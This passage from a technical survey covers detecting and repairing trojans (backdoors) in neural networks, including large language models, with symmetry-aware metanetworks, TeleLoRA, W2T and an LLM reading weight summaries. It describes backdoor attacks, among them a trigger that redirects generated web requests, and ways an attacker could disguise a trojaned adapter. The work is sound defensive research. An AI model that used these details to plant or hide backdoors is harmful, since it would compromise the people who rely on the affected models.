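The 2024 experiments used much smaller models. In one, a universal neural functional predicted how well 10,000 recurrent networks did arithmetic, with a Kendall's τ of 0.897, compared with 0.884 for weight statistics. In the transformer experiment, a functional served as the optimiser, computing weight updates for a two-block language model with four heads and embeddings of width 32. Across four optimisation tasks, including this one, the functional usually reached the lowest training loss. Zhou, Finn and Harrison left it to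 future work to show that one functional can handle different architectures.

### Relaxing strict equivariance

Strict equivariance forces many of a layer's coefficients to be zero or equal to each other. In Transformer-NFN, for example, it removes every term that uses the query matrix alone. Tran, Guérand and colleagues (2026), in *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks*, argue that strict equivariance is more than a weight-editing network needs. If two versions of a model compute the same function, their edited versions should also compute the same function, but the edited weights don't have to be related by the same transformation as the original weights.

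Instead of F(gv) = gF(v), a quasi-equivariant map needs only F(gv) = g′F(v), where g′ can be a different symmetry from g and can depend on both g and the weights v. They build such a map as

F(v) = α(v)β(v)

where β is an ordinary equivariant layer and α is a learned function whose output is itself a symmetry. For ReLU networks, α supplies positive scaling factors. For attention, it supplies matrices of the form I + ε sin(γ(v)), where γ is a learned network and ε is small enough to keep the matrix invertible.

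This adds no freedom for permutations, because training requires α to be continuous. A continuous function can't switch from one permutation to another, so α would have to assign the same permutation to every model.

The table gives Kendall's τ for predicting accuracy. The strict baselines are Transformer-NFN for the Small Transformer Zoo and a scale-equivariant network for small convolutional networks.

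| Inspected models | Strict | Strict, 58–69% more parameters | Quasi-equivariant, 4–5% more parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 0.922 | 0.923 | 0.926 |
| MNIST transformers | 0.905 | 0.907 | 0.911 |
| AGNews transformers | 0.910 | 0.913 | 0.914 |

The gains are small but require few extra parameters. Their source is unclear because accuracy is an invariant output, like a trojan verdict, and Tran, Guérand and colleagues note that invariance can't be relaxed. If Ψ is an invariant final layer, then Ψ(α(v)β(v)) = Ψ(β(v)), since applying any symmetry, including α(v), leaves Ψ's output unchanged. The same cancellation happens when several relaxed layers are stacked. The improvement must therefore come from something this formula leaves out, perhaps scaling factors that differ between channels. The relaxation makes more sense for trojan removal, where the output is a new set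 of weights.

They also added copies of the convolutional networks with neurons rescaled by factors of up to 10,000. The graph network by Kofinas and colleagues fell from a τ of 0.897 to 0.851, and weight statistics fell from 0.915 to 0.516, while the quasi-equivariant network still scored 0.924. A graph detector that respects only permutations is therefore still sensitive to rescaling. Tran, Guérand and colleagues have not yet extended their method to graph metanetworks.

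### The graph of a BERT-sized model

With the per-head encoding, the 12 blocks of BERT-base would have about 92,000 nodes and 78.5 million edges. Treating the embedding table as a linear layer from a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens brings the total to about 124,000 nodes and 102 million edges. One copy of the edge features, with 64 four-byte numbers per edge, takes 26 GB.

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues measured how much memory graph metanetworks use on 12-block vision transformers, using a 64 GB graphics card. An ordinary graph metanetwork with one message-passing step ran out of memory on models with more than 22 million parameters during training and more than 38 million at inference. Two steps didn't fit in memory even for a 21.7-million-parameter model. This is a serious limitation because the most distant nodes in that model's graph are 27 steps apart.

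Their hierarchical design performs one step on the full graph, then merges the neurons of each head or layer into a single node, and later merges the heads. Merging by symmetric statistics, such as the mean and maximum, preserves the invariance.

| Graph of the 21.7-million-parameter transformer | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons and weights | 46,951 | 19,817,472 |
| Heads | 208 | 363 |
| Layers | 88 | 123 |

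Further steps on the small graphs add almost no overhead. The version that needs the least memory replaces individual messages with row and column means in the step on the full graph, which cut training memory from 51.8 GiB for the ordinary graph network to 13.2 GiB. Only this version could process an 86-million-parameter vision transformer, whose blocks have the same dimensions as BERT-base's. If memory grows in proportion to the number of edges, training on BERT-base with its embedding table would take about 68 GiB, slightly more than the card holds. Leaving out the table would solve this but could discard traces of a trigger word.

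Sampling the edges is another option. According to Kalogeropoulos and colleagues, a graph network by Boris Knyazev and colleagues processed a 111-million-parameter language model using only 5% of its edges, but each prediction still took more than ten seconds. Sampling is also risky for trojan detection because if a trojan's trace is confined to 20 weights, a 5% sample has a 36% chance of missing all of them.

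### One detector for several architectures

For TrojAI's Round 9, Huster and colleagues had to divide 210 training models among nine classifiers. A graph metanetwork could in principle learn from all 210 at once, because its learned functions apply to any number of nodes and edges. A flattened-weight classifier can't, because vectors from different architectures differ in length and in which weight each position holds. Weight statistics also allow training on models from different architectures together, so they are the natural baseline.

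In 2023, Lim and colleagues tested how well a graph metanetwork could predict the accuracy of about 30,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers with between 970 and 87,658 parameters. The classifiers included convolutional networks, ResNets, vision transformers and networks that treat an image as a set of pixels. One baseline slid a one-dimensional convolution along the flattened weights, which lets it accept vectors of any length. Another treated all weights as interchangeable. The table gives Kendall's τ.

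| Training models | Interchangeable weights | Convolution on flattened weights | Graph metanetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 0.559 | 0.883 | 0.908 |
| 1,500 | 0.290 | 0.758 | 0.828 |
| Narrow networks only, tested on wider ones | 0.380 | 0.566 | 0.780 |

The graph metanetwork's lead was largest when training models were scarce or the test models were wider, both of which are likely in trojan detection. But all three methods trained on the same pooled collection, so the comparison doesn't show how much pooling helped.

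Kalogeropoulos and colleagues repeated the task in 2026 with much larger vision transformers, fine-tuned from public pretrained models. After training on models with 2 to 48 million parameters, their hierarchical network reached a τ of 0.849 on unseen architectures in the same size range, compared with 0.795 for weight statistics and 0.577 for an ordinary graph metanetwork. On architectures with 60 to 86 million parameters, τ fell to 0.207 for the hierarchical network and 0.445 for weight statistics. These larger models were also more accurate than most of the training models, so size was not the only difference.

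This is discouraging for an inspector who hopes to train a detector on small models and use it on large ones. Transfer to unfamiliar pretrained models was also poor. When Kalogeropoulos and colleagues held out all the fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model, τ on those copies was only 0.20, compared with 0.89 on new copies of the models used in training. A pooled trojan detector may therefore need reference models from each pretrained family.

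### A trojan test on image classifiers

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues also tested graph metanetworks as trojan detectors on ResNet18 image classifiers with about 11.2 million parameters. They trained 200 trojaned models for each of three attacks, poisoning between 5% and 50% of the training images. The first attack, BadNets, adds an opaque white patch to the image, the second blends in a faint version of the patch, and the third, WaNet, warps the whole image slightly. Each trojaned model had a clean twin trained with the same random seed and settings, and they kept both twins in the same split of the data. The table gives AUCs averaged over three runs.

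| Detector | Opaque patch | Faint patch | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Ordinary graph metanetwork | 0.977 | 0.454 | 0.553 |
| Hierarchical, message passing between layers | 0.896 | 1.000 | 0.970 |
| Hierarchical, attention between layers | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The best hierarchical network was almost perfect, but simple weight statistics came close. The difference matters more when the detector has to classify each model as trojaned or clean. On the opaque patch, weight statistics detected 77.5% of the trojaned models and the best hierarchical network detected 99.2%.

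The ordinary graph metanetwork did no better than chance on two of the attacks. Too few or too uniform training examples are a more likely cause than a lack of expressive power. Lim and colleagues had proved that graph metanetworks can compute this kind of weight statistic, at least for multilayer perceptrons, and the same network reached an AUC of 0.959 when trained on all three attacks together to identify which one, if any, a model contained.

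The test was fairly easy in other respects. The detectors were trained and tested on the same kinds of attack, and poisoning up to half of the training images may leave stronger traces than a careful attacker would. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues planted trojans only in ResNets, which have no attention layers, so the per-head encoding remains untested on this task.

In an experiment on predicting the accuracy of clean ResNet18 models, removing the hierarchical network's message-passing step between individual neurons did not lower τ, which was 0.898 without the step and 0.893 with it. The network could summarize each layer's weights immediately, as long as it then related the layers to one another, which suggests that its advantage comes from relating the layers. If the same holds for trojans, a detector could combine easily computed layer statistics with a small network that models how the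 layers connect. SRI's weight detectors discarded information about these connections.

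## Symmetric networks applied to large language models

The graph metanetworks of the previous section processed models with up to about 111 million parameters, whereas TrojAI's language models had up to 9 billion. SRI used a permutation-symmetric network, TeleLoRA, to repair models of roughly that size. Lin and colleagues designed it to generate a LoRA adapter that makes a language model ignore its trojan's trigger, but it does not detect whether the model has a trojan.

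### Generating a repair from activations

TeleLoRA doesn't read the weights of the model it repairs. Its input is a sample of activations, the vectors that a linear layer receives while the model processes some reference texts. With N texts and a layer that has H input coordinates, these vectors form an N × H matrix X. From X, TeleLoRA generates two matrices U and V, each with r rows and H columns, and changes the layer from y = Wx + b to

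y = W(I + VᵀU)x + b

The order of the reference texts should make no difference to this correction, and neither should the order of the r rows, since VᵀU is a sum over them. The H coordinates are different. If someone reorders them with a permutation matrix P, the layer receives Px and its weights become WPᵀ. An equivariant generator then returns UPᵀ and VPᵀ, and the repaired layer computes the same result as before:

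WPᵀ(I + PVᵀUPᵀ)Px = W(I + VᵀU)x

The generator uses SRI's einsum layers, which treat both the rows and the columns of X as reorderable. It produces two N × H matrices, and TeleLoRA takes r random rows from each as U and V. The generator has no separate rank axis, which saves memory. Lin and colleagues found that 50 reference activations were often sufficient and used a rank of 20 for trojans.

The same learned functions work for any H, so one generator can be used for models of different widths. Lin and colleagues trained a separate generator for each type of linear layer, such as query projections, and shared it across all layers of all models.

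### Fitting 8 billion parameters into 24 GB

SRI's raw-weight detector ran out of memory on a 24 GB graphics card, while TeleLoRA trained on several language models with up to 8 billion parameters within the same 24 GB. Much of the difference comes from TeleLoRA reading activations instead of raw weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, a query matrix has 16.8 million entries (4,096 × 4,096), while 50 activation vectors have 204,800. With the 128 channels used in SRI's example code, an intermediate tensor would take 8.6 GB for the weights and 105 MB for the activations.

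Training also has to pass gradients through the language model itself. Lin and colleagues split each training step into three phases:

1. Load one language model and generate the adapter for each of its layers.
2. Run the model with these adapters and calculate how each adapter weight affects the loss.
3. Go back through the layers one at a time, using those results to calculate the gradients for the generator.

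The generator handles each layer independently, so it needs to hold intermediate results for only one layer at a time. This cuts its memory use by a factor of 25 to 100. The second phase then needs the most memory, about as much as ordinary LoRA fine-tuning of the largest model.

### Attack success before and after

Lin and colleagues entered TeleLoRA in TrojAI's October 2024 mitigation round. Contestants received a clean Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters and a trojaned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. Lin's team added six public models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Phi families, and made 1,000 training examples for each of the eight models. Each example paired a question containing the trojan's trigger, or a jailbreak prompt if no trigger was available, with a clean model's answer to the question alone. NIST then tested the repairs on 21 other models, whose architectures and triggers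 it kept secret.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered prompts on which the trojan works. NIST combined it with the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, into a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × MMLU after / MMLU before

The table shows four entries from the leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce.

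| Entry | Attack success after repair | MMLU, trojaned models | MMLU, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspecta | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| TeleLoRA | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| TrojAI's example entry | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| A second SRI entry (SBU) | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

NIST and SRI didn't publish the attack success rate before repair, but it can be estimated from the other figures. On trojaned models alone, a final rate of 0.59 could give a fidelity of at most 0.41 unless MMLU improved. The average fidelity of 0.51 must therefore include the clean models, and the MMLU averages imply that there were nine clean models and 12 trojaned ones. If NIST counted the clean models as having no attack left to remove, and the models started with about the same MMLU as in the example entry, the scores of all the entries suggest an initial attack success rate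 of about 0.8.

TeleLoRA would then have reduced attack success by about a quarter, from 0.8 to 0.59. The repair also lowered the models' MMLU scores by 10% to 14%. The SBU entry reduced attack success further, but only by damaging the models so badly that they scored no better than guessing on MMLU.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether the generator transfers what it learns from one model to another. They gave each of eight language models examples of five different jailbreaks, then tested every model on all 40. TeleLoRA's perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the desired answers, was 10.96, compared with 11.31 for adapters trained only on a model's own five jailbreaks and 11.86 for adapters trained on all the examples. The improvement is modest, but it suggests that a symmetric network can share information between models of different widths.

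These experiments show that a symmetric network can be trained together with language models of 8 billion parameters, provided it doesn't have to process their full weight matrices. They provide little evidence about detection. Only one of the eight training models had a trojan, which is too few for learning to tell trojaned models from clean ones. Lin and colleagues also didn't report whether the adapters generated for trojaned models differ from those for clean ones. The clean models lost slightly more of their MMLU score than the trojaned ones did, so the size of this loss, at least, would be a poor indicator of a trojan.

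### Why adapters are a practical input

A detector that takes weights as input can also save memory by processing only a LoRA adapter. The adapter changes a weight matrix W to W + BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and rank r = 8, the two factors have 65,536 entries in total, 1/256 as many as the matrix itself.

An adapter also comes with a known base model, which fixes the order of the neurons, and the detector doesn't need to subtract a reference model. *Learning on LoRAs* (2024) points out that adapters generally lack the outer permutation symmetries of ordinary weight matrices, because the rows and columns of BA have to match those of W.

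But the factors have an ambiguity of their own. For any invertible r × r matrix G, replacing B with BG⁻¹ and A with GA leaves the update unchanged:

(BG⁻¹)(GA) = BA

This is the same invertible-matrix symmetry that attention has. At rank 8, G has 64 free entries for every adapted matrix. The following example uses rank 1, so G is a single number, here 1/2.

| | Original factors | Changed factors |
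|---|---|---|
| B (a column) | (3, 4) | (6, 8) |
| A (a row) | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Rows of BA | (0, 6), (0, 8) | (0, 6), (0, 8) |
| Lengths of B and A | 5, 2 | 10, 1 |
| Singular value of BA | 10 | 10 |
| Output and input directions | (0.6, 0.8), (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8), (0, 1) |

A classifier on the flattened factors would receive two different vectors for the same update. *Learning on LoRAs* avoids this by building the symmetry into the network. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) instead converts every adapter to a standard form that an ordinary transformer can process.

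### One form for every factorisation

The standard form is the singular value decomposition of BA. Calculating it directly would mean writing out the full matrix, so W2T starts with a QR decomposition of each factor. This splits a matrix into a set of perpendicular directions of length 1, Q, and a small square matrix, R. With B = Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ = Q₂R₂, the update becomes

BA = Q₁(R₁R₂ᵀ)Q₂ᵀ

The matrix in brackets is only r × r. W2T decomposes it into singular values Σ and directions S and T, so that R₁R₂ᵀ = SΣTᵀ. The full update then has output directions Q₁S, input directions Q₂T and singular values Σ. In the example, R₁ and R₂ are 5 and 2 for the original factors and 10 and 1 for the changed ones, so their product is 10 in both cases. Han and colleagues measured a median time of 0.78 milliseconds per update for this method, compared with 73 milliseconds for the direct one.

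Each singular value of a weight matrix, with its input and output directions, becomes one token. Learned maps compress the two directions into a shorter vector, which the singular value scales and shifts. One transformer compares the tokens from the same matrix and combines them, giving more weight to larger singular values. A second transformer compares the results for different matrices, using labels for each matrix's layer and type.

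This form is not completely unique. Reversing the signs of a component's input and output directions leaves the update unchanged, so W2T needs a rule for choosing the signs. If two singular values are equal, their directions can be chosen in infinitely many ways. If they are nearly equal, a tiny change in the weights can rotate the directions a long way, which abruptly changes the transformer's input. An equivariant network that reads the factors directly avoids this problem, but it must use specialised layers throughout.

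Han and colleagues compared W2T with GLNet, an equivariant network for adapters, and with ordinary networks that took the raw factors as input. In three tasks, the networks had to identify attributes of an adapter's training data: emotions in text, facial features, or traits of bird species. In the fourth, they had to predict how accurately the adapted model would answer science questions. The emotion and science tasks used adapters for Llama 3.2 3B, and the other two used adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4.

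| Reader | Treatment of the ambiguity | Emotions, AUC | Faces, AUC | Birds, AUC | Answer accuracy, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | None | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| GLNet | Built into the network | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| W2T | Removed from the data | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 |

On faces, GLNet and W2T did equally well, while the ordinary network did little better than guessing. When Han and colleagues removed the decomposition from W2T and gave its transformers the raw factors, its results on faces fell almost to the ordinary network's level. Handling the ambiguity was evidently essential for this task, but it made little difference whether this was done in the data or in the network. On emotions, GLNet did no better than guessing, so respecting the symmetry was not enough. Han and colleagues think W2T did better overall because a transformer can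 learn more complex relationships than GLNet's equivariant layers.

None of the labels concerned trojans. Logistic regression made no errors on the trojaned adapters described in the first section, so W2T would need a harder test to show an advantage. One such test could use trojans that change the directions of an update but keep its singular values close to those of a clean adapter.

W2T also guarantees the same result only for different factors of the same update. Two different updates can still produce models that compute the same function. In the two-neuron network from the first section, swapping the neurons changes the first-layer rows by (2, −3) and (−2, 3), and the output weights by (−6, 6). Both changes have rank 1, so an adapter for these two matrices could include the swap. A pair of neurons in a larger feed-forward layer can be swapped the same way, and an attacker with spare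 rank in a trojaned adapter could use such a swap to disguise it.

### Model size and training intensity

A detector that reads only adapters also avoids some of the difficulties that Reese and colleagues found with large models. They conclude that weight analysis works best on small models with a good reference population and becomes much less effective on large, complex architectures. Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, especially as the models grew.

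Part of their evidence comes from an experiment with ICSI's weight statistics, in which detection accuracy fell as the inspected models got larger, with the dataset and trigger type held fixed. They attribute this to a large model's ability to spread a trojan over many small weight changes, while a small model needs larger changes that stand out more. This is close to the spare-capacity conjecture, although that conjecture is about a model's size relative to the difficulty of its task.

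Reese and colleagues advise caution about this result because larger models increase the risk of overfitting and the architectures differed in more than size. A ResNet, for instance, may show clearer traces of a trojan than a VGG network, another image classifier. Across TrojAI, model size was also confounded with the amount of training data, because some of the rounds with the largest models had the fewest models to train on. A better test would vary the width of a single architecture, keep the number of features constant, and provide enough reference models at every size.

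Detectors succeeded on adapters for models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, far more than most of TrojAI's image classifiers had, which suggests that the total number of parameters is not decisive. How many numbers the detector has to examine for each labelled example probably matters more, as does how much of the difference between models comes from the trojan.

Detection also depends on how intensely the attacker trained the trojan. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2025) planted trojans in text classifiers based on RoBERTa, ELECTRA and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, using a typical benchmark training intensity, a higher one and a lower one. The paper tested a meta-classifier that reads aggregated weight statistics, taken from the winning entry in a trojan-detection competition. In one comparison, its detection rate fell from 100%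 to 0% when the training intensity changed.

Yan and colleagues also tested two trigger-inversion methods. They compared the three detectors on RoBERTa-base, using two datasets and three kinds of trigger. In 12 of the 18 comparisons, trojans from both unusual settings were harder to detect than those from the typical one. For the meta-classifier, this was partly because intense training moved the weight features far from those of the reference population.

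Permutation symmetry doesn't solve this problem, because it only accounts for changes in the order of the features, and here their size and distribution change. W2T might be affected too, since it keeps the singular values, which depend on how far training moved the weights. A reference population with a wider range of training intensities might help, but the defender would have to train more models. Yan and colleagues studied only misclassification attacks, so their results may not apply to trojans that change generated text.

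### A language model reads a summary

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, from November 2026, describes a rival approach that uses neither an equivariant network nor a reference population of trojaned models. In it, Fatih Bulut fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M to write code for web requests. When the prompt contained the trigger, a trojaned version sent the request to a different host by changing the ending ".test" to ".invalid".

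A script compares the fine-tuned weights with those of the base model and summarises the differences in two tables on one page. The first lists the vocabulary tokens that match the main directions in which the weights changed. The second lists tokens that the last feed-forward layer has become more likely to produce. One summary shows that the model now favours "invalid" where it would normally write "test", and that none of 22 clean fine-tuned models does this. GPT-6 Astra reads the summary and a description of the fine-tuning's intended purpose, then judges whether the fine-tuned model does anything else that affects security.

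As mentioned earlier, it flagged 40 of 47 trojaned models, and it described the change correctly in all 40. Of 320 clean models, each trained with its own random seed and data, it flagged 7, or 2.2%. Bulut also checked what the verdict depended on:

| Change to the review | Trojaned models flagged, of 47 |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Rows about the trojan removed | 0 |
| Same number of other rows removed | 41 |
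| Description permits the new host | 1 |

The same weight change can be an attack in one model and a requested feature in another. As the last row shows, the meta-classifiers in the earlier sections can't distinguish these cases because they receive only the weights.

The script probably accounts for much of this performance. A simple rule applied to the same page had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on cases that should be flagged and on cases that should not) of 88.8%, compared with 92.8% for GPT-6 Astra, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-6 Astra also did at least as well when it read a comparison of the two models' outputs on six ordinary tasks, flagging 46 of the 47. The weight summary failed completely on LoRA adapters.

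Bulut had designed the summary with this trojan in mind, and the results for other trojans were mixed. GPT-6 Astra flagged 14 of 16 models that redirected requests to another new destination, but only 6 of 15 that sent an additional request and none of 12 that changed a single character of the host name. Training intensity seems to matter here too. GPT-6 Astra flagged 15 of 16 models with the main trojan when the share of poisoned training examples was highest, and 11 of 16 when it was lowest.

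Part of Bulut's summary is independent of neuron order, although Bulut didn't design it around symmetry. The second table compares the last feed-forward layer's outputs before and after fine-tuning, and shuffling the layer's hidden neurons doesn't change these outputs. The first table is more vulnerable to shuffling because it subtracts the base model's weights in their stored order. Bulut didn't test shuffled models or any other attempt to evade the method.

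In a small repeat on Gemma 3 1B, GPT-6 Astra flagged all 9 trojaned models and none of the 27 clean ones. The telltale row also stood out about twice as far from the clean models as it had at 270 million parameters. These 36 models from one family are too few to overturn the trend that Reese and colleagues found, but they show that trojans aren't always harder to detect in larger models.

For still larger models, Bulut cites a concurrent study in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could read a model's weights and also run it. Attackers had planted trojans by editing a few neurons in models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of the 114 edited models, and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56%. Of the 103 unedited models, GPT-6 Astra flagged 1 and gave no verdict on the other 102, while Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 2.
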